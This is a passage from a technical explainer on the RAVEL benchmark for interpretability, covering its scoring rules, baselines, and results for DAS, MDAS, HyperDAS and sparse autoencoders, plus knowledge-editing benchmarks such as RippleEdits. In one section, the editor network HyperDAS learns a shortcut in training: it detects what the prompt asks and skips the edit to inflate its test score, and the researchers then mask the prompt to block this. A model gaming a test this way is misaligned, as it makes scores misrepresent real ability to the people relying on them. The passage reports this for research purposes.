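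The rule is short, but the table needs more than 21,000 values for the cities alone. Huang and colleagues collected the facts from public sources, including a list of cities with their time zones, the Nobel Prize website and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

### Facts that do not fit in one cell

A table lookup works best when each cell has one correct value and one way to write it. Countries nearly meet this condition, although their names can be longer than one token. Muratore and Mathis let the network generate two tokens, which is enough to tell "United States" from "United Kingdom".

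Coordinates are harder to score, because an answer that puts Paris at 48 degrees north instead of 49 is still roughly right. When Huang and colleagues checked which prompts Llama 2 answered correctly, they accepted any latitude or longitude within two degrees of the true value. With the same margin for scoring swaps, some pairs would no longer test anything. Paris has latitude 49 in the data, and Seattle has 48 according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for RAVEL*. If Paris is the base, Seattle the source and latitude the target, the expected answer is 48, but an unchanged answer of 49 would also be scored as correct.

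Verb definitions and occupations' duties have no standard wording, so the researchers read the network's answers and judged whether they made sense. They also allowed for variations in how the network transcribed pronunciations. Reading the answers is feasible for the unedited network, which has to answer each prompt only once, but much less so for edited networks. The verb test in the Entity split has about 12,000 swaps, and every new method produces a new set of answers. A program can score these only if it has a text to compare them with.

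Gender bias differs from the other attributes because no reference work lists its correct value. It is the pronoun the network uses for a person in a given job, for example after "The photographer left early because". Huang and colleagues checked whether the network's choice was consistent across several prompts. The value in the table therefore describes the network rather than photographers.

Some entities have two correct values for the same attribute. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains the labelling rule with a base prompt about Albert Einstein's field of study and a source prompt that mentions Marie Curie. The expected answer changes to "chemistry" if the edit targets the field of study, but stays "physics" if it targets the birth year. But Curie won Nobel Prizes in both physics and chemistry, so a feature could transfer her field and the network could still answer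 "physics", which the test would count as no change.

Names can also be ambiguous. Springfield is in the United States whichever Springfield the prompt refers to, but its latitude depends on which one. The dataset card describes an ID for every entity that distinguishes it from others with the same name, but the network receives only the name and the rest of the prompt.

The expected answer can also be wrong. In another illustration, Sun and colleagues swap in Curie's birth year for Einstein's and expect 1879 to become 1934, but Curie was born in 1867 and died in 1934. This error is in the paper's introduction and may not be in the data, but a network that retrieved the right year would be marked wrong against that label. One of RAVEL's time-zone templates begins by wrongly stating that Los Angeles is in "America/Santiago". Anyone can verify the 32 in the carry example by redoing the sum,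 whereas checking an entry in a table of facts requires another source.

### What an edit can score without finding anything

The two trivial edits in the Paris–Tokyo table provide a baseline for the Disentangle score. The figures that follow are calculated from the definitions, not taken from published measurements, and assume that the base and source entities differ in every attribute.

An edit that does nothing leaves the network's answers unchanged. On the Isolate tests, the network is right as often as it is without an edit, which is 97.1% of the time for the selected cities. On the Cause tests, it scores about zero because it keeps giving the base city's value instead of the source city's. The Disentangle score is therefore half of 97.1%, or 48.6%. The average Disentangle score over the five entity types is 47.7%.

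A perfect full-vector swap makes the network answer as if the prompt were about the source city. The Cause score is 97.1% and the Isolate score is zero, so the Disentangle score is again 48.6%. Huang and colleagues measured 40.5% for the full-vector swap on the Entity split, lower than the score for making no edit. One likely reason is that the swap replaces only one vector. After an edit at "is", the network can still use what it computed at "Par", so its answer may fit neither Paris nor Tokyo.

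Trivial edits score higher if the two entities share a value. Paris and Rome are both in Europe, so an edit that does nothing passes the Cause test for the continent. RAVEL's pairs seem to avoid this. For the size of physical objects, one method's feature did almost nothing, with a Cause score of 2.0% and an Isolate score of 98.0%. Size has only four possible values, so if the researchers had paired objects at random, at least a quarter of the pairs would have had the same size, and the feature's Cause score would have been much higher.

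These baselines depend on giving the two kinds of test equal weight. If a researcher instead pooled all the city tests, with equally many prompts about each of the six attributes, five out of six tests would require no change. An edit that did nothing would then be right about 83% of the time, before allowing for the network's own mistakes. Mueller and colleagues report a single accuracy for RAVEL, but half of their base prompts ask about the targeted attribute, so this accuracy is much like an average of Cause and Isolate. They also drop the prompts that the network gets wrong, so an edit that does nothing scores at least 50%.

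### Arithmetic or harmonic mean

A Disentangle score near 50% can therefore come from a feature that half works or from an edit that found nothing. The harmonic mean of Cause (C) and Isolate (I) would separate these cases, because it is zero whenever either score is zero:

$$\text{harmonic mean} = \frac{2CI}{C + I}$$

The next table, also a calculation, compares the two means on four edits, none of which finds a feature for the attribute.

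| Edit | Cause | Isolate | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 97.1% | 48.6% | 0% |
| Full-vector swap on every prompt | 97.1% | 0% | 48.6% | 0% |
| Full-vector swap if a coin lands heads | 48.6% | 48.6% | 48.6% | 48.6% |
| Full-vector swap if the prompt asks about the target | 97.1% | 97.1% | 97.1% | 97.1% |

The choice of mean matters in practice. Sun and colleagues trained a second network to choose which tokens and directions to swap for each pair of prompts. One variant learned to do very little. On Nobel laureates, it had a Cause score of 2.0% and an Isolate score of 98.8%, which give an arithmetic mean of 50.4% but a harmonic mean of 3.9%. Over all five entity types, its Disentangle score averaged 54.8%, while the harmonic mean of the same scores averaged about 21%.

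The arithmetic mean is still an accuracy, the share of correct answers on a test that gives each kind of question equal weight. The harmonic mean has no such simple interpretation, and it is very sensitive to small changes in a low score. If that variant's Cause score on Nobel laureates rose from 2% to 4%, the harmonic mean would almost double, while the arithmetic mean would rise by one point.

The arithmetic mean is steadier partly because errors in Cause and Isolate can cancel out. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the RAVEL test five times on the same sparse autoencoder with different random seeds. The Disentangle score averaged 70.6% with a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, compared with 1.9 points for the Cause score. For the average to vary so little, the Isolate score must have fallen by about as much as the Cause score rose, and vice versa.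 This makes Disentangle convenient for comparing methods, but two runs with the same score may strike a different balance between changing the target and protecting the rest. Huang and colleagues found that larger features generally shift this balance, raising Cause and lowering Isolate.

The last edit in the table swaps everything when the prompt asks about the targeted attribute and does nothing otherwise, and neither mean penalises it. Sun and colleagues realised that their second network could learn to do this by checking whether the name of the targeted attribute matched the language model's activations on the base prompt, since it received both. They therefore hid the part of the base prompt that reveals which attribute it asks about. Ordinary DAS can't switch its edit on and off in this way, because it learns one subspace for each attribute and swaps it on every prompt.

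## How methods have scored on RAVEL

Ordinary DAS trains only on swaps that should change the answer. If the target is the continent, every training prompt is about the continent, so training does not penalize a subspace that also encodes the language. Huang and colleagues therefore used RAVEL to test ordinary DAS, a new version that also trains on the Isolate questions, and five other methods. The new version scored highest in their 2024 results, but several of the others did no better than leaving the network unchanged.

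### Seven ways to choose a feature

All seven methods edit the vector at the last token of the entity's name. They differ in how they split the vector into features and how they pick the ones to swap.

- Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activation vectors vary most. It uses no labels, so the researchers then train a classifier to predict the attribute from these directions, and swap the ones that get enough weight.
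- A sparse autoencoder also learns without labels. Huang and colleagues trained theirs on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each entity type. It expands the vector's 4,096 numbers into 16,384 features and rebuilds the vector from the few that are active. A classifier again picks which features to swap. The rebuilt vector never quite equals the original, so even an edit that changes no feature can disturb the network.
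- A relaxed linear adversarial probe (RLAP) sets two learners against each other. One removes a subspace from the vector, and the other tries to predict the attribute from what is left. The subspace whose removal hurts the prediction most becomes the feature.
- Differential binary masking (DBM) works with the original neurons. It learns a number between 0 (keep) and 1 (swap) for each neuron, and training gradually forces these numbers to one end or the other.
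- DAS learns a subspace instead of a set of neurons.
- Multi-task DBM (MDBM) and multi-task DAS (MDAS) add the Isolate questions to the training of DBM and DAS.

The comparison is uneven by design. PCA and the autoencoder learn their features without any information about the test, and RLAP is given only the attribute values. The other four methods train on swaps with expected answers, the same kind of task RAVEL uses for scoring.

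### How MDAS protects the other attributes

MDAS learns one subspace for each attribute and swaps it exactly as DAS does. Only the loss is different. For a targeted attribute A and the m other attributes B, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MDAS}}(W) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{Cause}}(W) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{B \neq A}\mathcal{L}_{B}(W)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cause}}(W) = -\frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{(b,s)}\log p_W\!\left(A(s)\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{B}(W) = -\frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{(b,s)}\log p_W\!\left(B(b)\right)$$

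The Cause term is the ordinary DAS loss, which falls as the edited network gives more probability to the source entity's value. The term for each other attribute falls as the network gives more probability to the base entity's value, which the edit should leave unchanged.

In an invented example, the base is Paris, the source is Tokyo, the target attribute is the continent, and the only other attribute is the language. After swapping a wide subspace, the network gives "Asia" a probability of 0.9 but "French" only 0.2. With a narrower subspace, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.8. Under ordinary DAS, the wide subspace has the lower loss, 0.11 compared with 0.36. MDAS adds a penalty for the damage to "French", which is 1.61 for the wide subspace and 0.22 for the narrow one. The totals are 1.71 and 0.58, so the narrow subspace has the lower loss under MDAS.

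### The 2024 scores on Llama 2 7B

The table gives Disentangle scores averaged over the five entity types, and the two component scores for cities on the Entity split. All figures are percentages. The last row is the calculated score of an edit that does nothing.

| Method | Training signal | Entity split | Context split | Cities: Cause | Cities: Isolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | none | 39.5 | 39.1 | 42.2 | 35.2 |
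| Full-vector swap | none | 40.5 | 39.5 | – | – |
| Sparse autoencoder | none | 48.6 | 46.8 | 23.7 | 81.9 |
| RLAP | attribute values | 48.8 | 50.9 | 46.2 | 51.6 |
| DBM | expected answers | 52.2 | 49.8 | 61.0 | 52.6 |
| MDBM | expected answers | 53.7 | 53.9 | 59.9 | 63.8 |
| DAS | expected answers | 56.5 | 57.3 | 73.0 | 51.3 |
| MDAS | expected answers | 60.1 | 65.6 | 57.1 | 89.8 |
| No edit | none | about 48 | about 48 | about 0 | 97.1 |

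On the Entity split, PCA and the full-vector swap scored seven to eight points below the edit that does nothing. PCA usually did best with its largest features, which behaved much like a full swap. For verbs, these features had a Cause score of 78.6% and an Isolate score of 4.0%.

The sparse autoencoder and RLAP scored only about one point higher than making no edit. The autoencoder's score averages quite different results. Its feature for a city's language had a Cause score of only 5.0%, while its feature for the country changed the answer 70.0% of the time but left the other attributes unchanged only 40.4% of the time. RLAP's score shows again that an accurate probe doesn't guarantee a successful edit. For entities seen in training, linear classifiers could read all 23 attributes from the vector with at least 99% accuracy, yet RLAP's features scored only 50.9% on the Context split.

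On the Entity split, DBM scored 4.5 points above doing nothing, DAS 8.8 points and MDAS 12.4 points. For cities, the gain from DAS to MDAS came entirely from Isolate, which rose by 38.5 points while Cause fell by 15.9. In a typical case, the country feature, DAS changed the country 83.8% of the time but left the other attributes intact only 30.1% of the time. MDAS changed the country 65.6% of the time and left the other attributes intact 82.7% of the time. The MDAS feature is better by most standards, although it fails to change the country in about a third of cases.

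MDAS scored lower than DAS on verbs (49.5% against 51.8%). Neither method found the past tense. The DAS feature had a Cause score of 92.0% and an Isolate score of 11.9%, which is close to a full swap, while the MDAS feature had a Cause score of 1.2% and an Isolate score of 88.4%, which is close to no edit. A Nobel laureate's birth year was even harder to edit. No method changed it more than 2.3% of the time on the Entity split, possibly because the last token of a name does not encode it.

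MDAS's lead on new entities also depends on averaging Cause and Isolate arithmetically. If we instead take the harmonic mean for each attribute and then average as before, DAS gets 44.6% on the Entity split and MDAS gets 42.1%. MDAS still leads on the Context split, 58.1% to 50.7%. We calculated these figures from the published scores, and they are a little unfair to both methods because Huang and colleagues chose the size of each feature to maximise the arithmetic mean. They also ran each method only once on the test data.

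### Attributes separate towards the middle layers

Scores also depend on the layer where the researcher makes the swap. Huang and colleagues tested the MDAS feature for country across the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B. In the earliest layers, features that worked on the training cities failed on new ones, so Cause was low. Cause was fairly high from layer 8, but Isolate was only about 50% there. By layer 16, Isolate had risen to about 80% and Disentangle reached its peak.

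The early vector at a city's name may hold the facts in a form that no single subspace can separate, and later layers may then separate them. But the evidence covers only one attribute and one token, and a different method might separate the attributes at an earlier layer. For the results in the table, the researchers edited layer 16 for cities and layer 7 for the other four entity types.

### HyperDAS: a network that picks the edit

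MDAS depends on the researcher to choose the token. For "Vienna", which Llama 3 splits into several pieces, that means always editing at "nna". The second network that Sun and colleagues trained in 2025 makes this choice itself, and adapts the subspace to the attribute. Its name is HyperDAS, and it works in four steps:

1. It reads a description of the target in plain words, such as "the country of a city", and attends to the language model's activations on the base and source prompts. It condenses all this into one vector.
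2. It scores every pairing of a base token with a source token, and also the option of leaving a base token alone.
3. It starts from a learned subspace and reflects it in a direction that depends on the vector from the first step.
4. It swaps the part of the activation in the reflected subspace from the chosen source token into the chosen base token.

The reflection in step 3 is a Householder transformation. If v is the direction, it multiplies the learned matrix R′ by H to get the matrix R for this edit:

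$$H = I - 2\,\frac{v v^\top}{v^\top v}, \qquad R = R'H$$

Reflection preserves lengths and angles, so the new directions stay perpendicular to each other. A single HyperDAS model can therefore produce a different subspace for each attribute without learning each one separately. Sun and colleagues used 128-dimensional subspaces of the 4,096-dimensional space.

Gradient descent can't handle an all-or-nothing choice of token, so during training HyperDAS uses fractional scores and can write a mixture of several source tokens into the base. For the test, the researchers keep only the strongest pairings, so each base token receives the activation of at most one source token. They also add a training penalty to discourage mixtures. Without the penalty, a model for occupations scored about 94% with mixtures but did badly when it was limited to single pairings. With too strong a penalty, it blended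 all the tokens, scored almost perfectly in training conditions and failed completely in the test.

The table compares three methods on Llama 3 8B. Each cell lists the Cause score, then the Isolate score. The HyperDAS column shows the main version, which uses a separate model for each entity type. The last column shows a single model that covers all five types and treats base and source symmetrically.

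| Entity type | MDAS | HyperDAS | HyperDAS, symmetric, all types |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 55.8 / 77.9 | 70.8 / 93.9 | 16.8 / 94.7 |
| Nobel laureate | 56.0 / 93.5 | 55.4 / 95.1 | 2.0 / 98.8 |
| Occupation | 50.7 / 88.1 | 50.4 / 99.1 | 6.1 / 97.3 |
| Physical object | 85.0 / 97.9 | 92.7 / 97.2 | 21.6 / 99.3 |
| Verb | 74.3 / 79.6 | 93.0 / 98.9 | 13.6 / 97.8 |
| Average Disentangle | 76.0 | 84.7 | 54.8 |

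About four fifths of HyperDAS's lead over MDAS comes from cities and verbs, where it improved both the Cause and Isolate scores. The two methods scored almost the same on Nobel laureates. The last column shows the variant that learned to do very little, which changes the targeted attribute in only 12% of cases on average.

The 76.0% for MDAS comes from a different setup, so it does not mean that the method had improved since 2024. Sun and colleagues used another language model and kept only two of the four verb attributes. They also tested on new prompts about entities that were all in the training data, which makes the experiment closer to the Context split.

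Despite its scores, HyperDAS is also inconsistent about where it reads and writes an attribute. For city names with three tokens, the main version nearly always read the attribute from the last token of the source name but tended to write it to the second-last token of the base name. If a feature really holds the country, a researcher would expect to read and write it in the same place. This mismatch was the reason for trying symmetric versions. With one symmetric model per entity type, the average fell to 76.9%, mostly because of verbs, while the score for cities rose slightly.

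HyperDAS's choice of token made more sense at some layers than at others. Both HyperDAS and MDAS did best around layer 15, where HyperDAS mostly edited the entity's name. At layer 29, in prompts formatted like a data file, it often chose punctuation, where nobody had thought to look for attributes. Training HyperDAS for one epoch on the country of a city took about 2.4 times as much computation as training MDAS. A single HyperDAS model for all 23 attributes needs less memory than training MDAS on all of them together, but the asymmetric version of that model scored about 81%, lower than separate models for each entity type.

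### The shortcut that HyperDAS could have taken

HyperDAS could have scored well by swapping everything when the prompt asks about the target and doing nothing otherwise. In Sun and colleagues' example, the base prompt is "Vienna, known for its Imperial palaces, is a city in the country of", the source is "I love Paris", and the target is the latitude. The answer should stay "Austria", and HyperDAS is supposed to achieve this by swapping a subspace that holds the latitude but not the country.

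But if HyperDAS detects that the prompt asks for the country, it can make no edit, and the answer will be right. The Isolate score then no longer tests whether the subspace leaves other attributes alone, because nothing is swapped on the Isolate prompts. Sun and colleagues report that HyperDAS learned to do this in training.

Their remedy hides the base prompt from the first mention of the attribute onward, so in the example HyperDAS receives "Vienna" but not "country". It also can't select a hidden token to edit.

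Another of their experiments suggests that this worked. They removed the subspace from HyperDAS, so that at each token it could only replace the whole vector or leave it alone. An editor limited in this way needs the shortcut to do well on both scores. On cities it scored 0.8% on Cause and 97.4% on Isolate, which is what it would score by making no edits. If it could still tell what the prompt was asking, it could have scored far higher on Cause without lowering its Isolate score.

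Answers that an edit should leave unchanged are harder to protect when the prompt starts with a worked example. In "city to country: Toronto is in Canada. Vienna is in", the vector at "Vienna" may already contain information that the prompt asks for a country.

### Sparse autoencoders after 2024's first results

Huang and colleagues used a classifier to pick the autoencoder's features, which may have put the autoencoder at a disadvantage. In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) instead learned a mask over the features using the expected answers, as DBM does with neurons. They tested four autoencoders that others had published for GPT-2 small, and tried only to separate a city's country from its continent. Because GPT-2 small is poor at geography, they put five worked examples in every prompt and kept just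 40 cities, all with single-token names.

These are the scores in layer 1 when the target was the country:

| Features | Cause (country) | Isolate (continent) | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 71 |
| OpenAI autoencoder | 95 | 51 | 73 |
| Bloom autoencoder | 49 | 36 | 43 |
| Apollo autoencoder, first version | 84 | 24 | 54 |
| Apollo autoencoder, second version | 86 | 33 | 59 |
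| DAS | 94 | 93 | 94 |

The DAS results show that the network stores the two facts in separable subspaces. DAS's score stayed about the same through the first seven layers, then fell as the network moved the information away from the city's token. Among the autoencoders, only OpenAI's scored about as well as plain neurons, partly because the others lose more information when they reconstruct the vector. Even with no swap, replacing the vector with the Bloom autoencoder's reconstruction left only 56% of the network's knowledge about these cities, compared with 95% for OpenAI's.

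The 71% for neurons is weak evidence that the method separated country from continent. The mask swapped 89% of the neurons when the target was the country and 12% when it was the continent, so it swapped nearly everything in one case and almost nothing in the other. In both cases, the continent answer was right slightly less than half of the time. This would happen without any separation if nearly half of the city pairs were on the same continent, which is possible because Chaudhary and Geiger paired the 40 cities in every combination. The OpenAI autoencoder's 73% could have the same explanation.

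*SAEBench* made RAVEL a routine test for autoencoders in 2025. Its version uses Google's Gemma 2 2B and two entity types, cities and Nobel laureates, with three attributes each. The mask that selects features is trained on equal numbers of Cause and Isolate questions. To estimate what score is achievable, the researchers trained a subspace and a mask together with full supervision, and got a Disentangle score of 87%.

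Of the seven kinds of autoencoder compared, Matryoshka autoencoders scored highest on RAVEL. They learn broad and narrow features at the same time, while other kinds tend to split a broad concept into fragments as they get larger. Scores were also higher for autoencoders with more than 400 features active at once, although researchers usually aim for 20 to 200 because sparser features are easier to interpret. With few active features, each may have to combine several concepts, which can make attributes harder to separate.

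The 2026 results don't change this picture much. Chanin repeatedly tested one of Google's autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. It had a Cause score of 67.6% and a Disentangle score of 70.6%, which implies an Isolate score of about 73.6%. The Disentangle score is well above the score for doing nothing, but about 16 points below the supervised result from *SAEBench*. Chanin also calculated that a difference between two single runs must be 0.4 points for Disentangle, or 7.5 for Cause, before it is likely to be real.

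Chanin then trained four variants of the Matryoshka autoencoder three times each. Disentangle was one of only seven measures, out of 34, that reliably distinguished the variants. A different variant had the highest Cause score in each of the three rounds, so a difference in Cause score between two similar autoencoders may be due to chance. *C²R* (2026) introduces a training penalty against features that split or absorb one another, and finds that autoencoders trained with it perform about as well on RAVEL as those trained without it.

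### How well a random subspace does

Muratore and Mathis added a swap of randomly chosen directions, which none of these experiments includes. They followed the protocol of the MIB benchmark, which reports one accuracy for each of three city attributes. At each layer they took the accuracy at the better of two token positions, then averaged over all layers. The table shows these averages for Gemma 2 2B, with the best single layer's accuracy in brackets. The scores for the full vector, masks and DAS are from Mueller and colleagues' benchmark.

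| Part swapped | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full vector | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 45 (56) |
| Random subspace | 61 (62) | 50 (51) | 55 (55) |
| Mask over neurons | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 54 (58) |
| Mask over principal components | 63 (70) | 47 (53) | 50 (56) |
| Mask over autoencoder features | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 53 (59) |
| PSI | 68 (80) | 54 (60) | 59 (64) |
| DAS | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 62 (70) |

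PSI is Muratore and Mathis's own method, which learns a subspace as DAS does but takes the expected answers from the network's outputs.

A random subspace scores 61% on the continent without any training, probably because swapping it changes almost nothing. The network then passes on the half of the prompts that ask about something else, and on those where both cities are on the same continent. If this is right, about 22% of the pairs that test the continent share one, since these pairs make up the other half of the prompts and add 11 points to the score. By the same reasoning, about 10% of the pairs that test language share one, and almost none of those that test country do, which is plausible because countries are the most varied of the three.

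The other scores look much weaker when compared with the random subspace. DAS scores 75% on the continent, which is 14 points above the random subspace and closes 36% of the gap between it and a perfect score. DAS closes only 14% of that gap for the country and 16% for the language. The autoencoder features score three points above the random subspace on the continent and slightly below it on the country and the language.

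Averages over all layers are a harsh test because they include layers where the tested tokens may no longer hold the attribute. In its best layer, DAS covers 61% of the distance for continent and 33% for each of the other two attributes. So it separates the three attributes to some extent, but far from cleanly. On Llama 3.1 8B, the averages over all layers were almost the same, with DAS at 75%, 58% and 63% and the random subspace at 62%, 51% and 56%.

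## Country and continent: whether other facts should stay fixed

All the Isolate scores so far rest on the assumption that changing a city's country should leave its continent unchanged. But Japan is in Asia, so if an edit changes Paris's country to Japan, the network might reasonably answer that Paris is in Asia. RAVEL counts this answer as an error, but whether it is one depends on the causal model, and more than one causal model fits the facts.

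### Two causal models of the same cities

In the lookup model that Mueller and colleagues wrote out for RAVEL, each attribute depends only on the city, so changing one attribute never changes another. In an alternative model, the city determines the country and the country determines the continent, while the language still depends only on the city. If T is the table of facts about cities and K is a table that gives each country's continent, the two rules for a city e are

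$$\text{independent: } \text{continent}(e) = T[e, \text{continent}] \qquad \text{dependent: } \text{continent}(e) = K[\text{country}(e)]$$

Without an edit, both rules give the same answer for nearly every city. The exceptions are in Russia and Turkey, which both have cities on two continents. The table shows the expected answers after a researcher replaces one of Paris's attributes with Tokyo's.

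| Attribute swapped | Question about Paris | Independent attributes | Country determines continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | country | Japan | Japan |
| Country | continent | **Europe** | **Asia** |
| Country | language | French | French |
| Continent | country | France | France |
| Continent | continent | Asia | Asia |
| Continent | language | French | French |

The models differ in one row. If the network answers "Europe" after the country swap, it succeeds under the first model and fails under the second. The reverse is true if it answers "Asia". This difference can change a feature's score considerably. For example, a country feature that always changed the continent too, but nothing else, would have an Isolate score of 80% in RAVEL and 100% under the second model.

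Swapping the continent leaves Paris in France under both models, because an intervention on a causal model affects only the variables that depend on the edited one, and the country does not depend on the continent. A person who learned that Paris was in Asia would probably conclude that it was not in France, but intervening on a variable does not change its causes. Even the second model can therefore place Paris in both France and Asia.

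The second model's answers are also easier to produce by accident. Swapping a wide subspace that holds both the country and the continent would transfer both, so the network would answer "Japan" and "Asia" even if it never derives the continent from the country. To show that it does derive the continent this way, a researcher would need to find a feature that holds only the country and swap it before the network computes the continent.

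### Which attributes separated in Llama 2

Huang and colleagues checked how the features for city attributes affect each other in Llama 2 7B. They swapped the feature for one attribute and counted how often each other attribute took on the source city's value. Swapping the DAS feature for continent changed the time zone 62% of the time. Whichever attribute DAS targeted, swapping its feature also tended to change the continent and the time zone.

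The second causal model doesn't predict this pattern, because in that model the continent changes with the country but not with the latitude or the language. A simpler explanation is that ordinary DAS isn't trained to keep other attributes out of its subspace. Spelling may also contribute to the 62%. Most time zones in RAVEL start with the name of the continent, as in "Asia/Shanghai", so a feature that makes "Asia" more probable also helps produce the first part of the answer.

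MDAS, which also trains on the Isolate questions, made these side effects much smaller. It could change the country and usually leave the continent unchanged, which would be impossible if the later layers computed the continent from the feature that MDAS swapped. It could also separate language from continent. But it couldn't fully separate country from language, or latitude from longitude, and the other four supervised methods (RLAP, DBM, MDBM and DAS) had trouble with the same pairs.

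Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the network's knowledge may be organised so that changing one of these attributes unavoidably changes the other. Their interpretation is supported by the fact that methods with different training objectives agree. However, all five methods edit the same token and look for neurons or linear subspaces, so they could all miss the same way of changing one attribute without the other.

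The two pairs probably need different explanations. A city's country is a good guide to its language, but its latitude is a poor guide to its longitude. Latitude and longitude are alike in the form of the answer, since both are numbers in a similar range. Sun and colleagues found a similar overlap in Llama 3 8B. The vectors that HyperDAS uses to choose a subspace for each attribute mostly formed separate clusters, but those for latitude and longitude were very similar. So two attributes can be hard to separate even when neither follows from the other.

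A high Isolate score can hide frequent errors on a single attribute. The MDAS feature for latitude scored 91.4% on new cities, averaged over five other attributes, so their error rates add up to 43 percentage points. If all the errors were on longitude, editing the feature would have wrongly changed the longitude in 43% of cases, nearly as often as it changed the latitude (47.6%).

For language, MDAS reduced the side effects largely by changing the language less often. On new prompts, the DAS feature changed the language 54.0% of the time and left the other attributes intact 27.7% of the time. For MDAS, the figures were 20.0% and 90.3%.

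*Bucketing the Good Apples* reports a similar failure in Llama 3.1 8B, where the MDAS feature for language had an IIA of only 14.3% on new data. When the researchers grouped cities by which swaps succeeded, they found an English-speaking group and a Spanish-speaking group, with an IIA of about 98% within each group. Swaps between cities with different languages mostly failed. The 98% is weak evidence that the feature holds the language, because a swap between two cities that share a language should leave the answer unchanged. The researchers conclude that MDAS can isolate an attribute by "collapsing the target representation".

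### Tests that require related facts to change

Knowledge editing, a neighbouring field, aims to update facts in a language model, usually by changing its weights so that the update lasts beyond a single prompt. Its tests used to check that the model had learned the new fact and that unrelated facts had stayed the same. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, argue that facts that depend on the edited one should change too. If an edit moves Rome from Italy to France, they expect the Colosseum to be in France and the language spoken in Rome to change, whereas RAVEL would require the language to stay Italian.

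The RippleEdits benchmark has six kinds of test. The examples below are all based on an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Test | Example | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Nicholas's siblings now include Prince | yes |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings now include Nicholas's | yes |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) now include Nicholas | yes |
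| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has the new sibling too | yes |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | no |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is still the same | no |

The last two tests resemble Isolate. *PropMEND* (2025), which trains a second network to spread an edit to related facts, groups the six tests in the same way. RippleEdits and RAVEL differ mainly in how they decide which facts should stay the same. For each of 54 relations, Cohen and colleagues listed the other relations that depend on it, with a rule for working out the new values. Changing a person's mother, for example, affects who their siblings, aunts and uncles are. Any relation not on the list should stay the same. These lists serve the same purpose as the links between variables in a causal model, and RAVEL is the special case in which every list is empty.

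The researchers tested three editing methods on models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. Average accuracy was only 38 to 66%, even though they counted only successful edits and questions the model could answer beforehand. On GPT-2, the methods got 27 to 39% of the logical generalizations right, and 34 to 39% of the facts that should have stayed the same under relation specificity. They therefore both missed changes that should have followed from the edit and altered facts that should have stayed the same. Leaving the weights unchanged and starting the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact, was much simpler and worked best.

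*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests the consequences of an edit with questions that combine several facts. If an edit replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as British prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should also change. Before editing, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J answered 40.5% of such questions correctly. After it was edited with ROME, a method that rewrites a fact in the weights of one layer, the model recalled 88.3% of the new facts but answered only 7.4% of the combined questions correctly, or 19.9% when prompted to reason step by step.

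A two-step question shows how RAVEL and knowledge editing can conflict. Suppose a researcher swaps Tokyo's country into Paris and asks, "On which continent is the country that Paris is in?" A network that first retrieves "Japan" should answer "Asia". But RAVEL counts "Europe" as correct for the prompt "Paris is in the continent of", although the two prompts mean almost the same thing. The lookup model avoids the contradiction only because it has no rule for two-step questions.

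More recent editing methods still have trouble changing the right facts while protecting the rest. *SUIT* (2025) compares its method with the earlier AlphaEdit on 100 RippleEdits edits about well-known subjects. SUIT was more accurate than AlphaEdit on logical generalization (25.7% versus 21.0%) but less accurate on relation specificity (50.0% versus 59.7%). Even correct answers may require little reasoning. *PropMEND* points out that for 31.9% of the test questions about consequences, the answer appears word for word in the edit, so a model can copy it.

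Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, tested five editing methods on GPT-J. On average, the methods made 62.5% of the changes that should follow from an edit, but also altered 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. Facts were more likely to change by mistake if their internal representations were close to that of the edited fact. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) likewise finds that overlap between two facts' representations helps predict whether editing one will disturb the other. Both results are correlations, but they suggest that edits spread to facts the network represents similarly, whether or not those facts follow logically from the edit. The overlap between latitude and longitude in RAVEL could be an example of this.

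### What a single edit leaves undecided

Even a hand-written list of dependencies can't always settle which facts should change. In the table above, Prince keeps his mother when he gains a sibling, Nicholas. But when Cohen and colleagues explain their rules, they include one that siblings have the same mother, which would change Prince's mother to Nicholas's mother. Both answers are reasonable, depending on whether we keep the facts about Prince's parents fixed or those about Nicholas's.

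Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EVEDIT*, call the facts that an edit holds fixed its deduction anchor, and show that an edit's consequences are undefined without one. If an edit puts the Eiffel Tower in Tokyo, the tower is now in Japan if Tokyo's country is fixed, but Tokyo is now in France if the tower's country is fixed. They prove that keeping every fact that doesn't directly contradict the edit, as they say RippleEdits implicitly does, leads to contradictions. The same problem arises if an edit puts Paris in Japan, because a model can't consistently hold that Paris is in both Japan and Europe, that Japan is in Asia, and that a city is on the same continent as its country.

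Language models also seem to be affected by this ambiguity. When Liu and colleagues started a prompt by stating that one city was near another in a different country, the models became less certain which country the first city was in. The effect appeared to be larger in models that reason better. Liu and colleagues propose describing an event that causes the change, which indicates what else would be different.

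In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) connect the difficulty to the long-standing philosophical problem of how a rational person should revise their beliefs. If we learn that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, we can't tell from that alone whether both are American or both are Canadian. An edit that puts Seattle's Space Needle in London has a similar problem, because it comes without a source or context to help interpret it.

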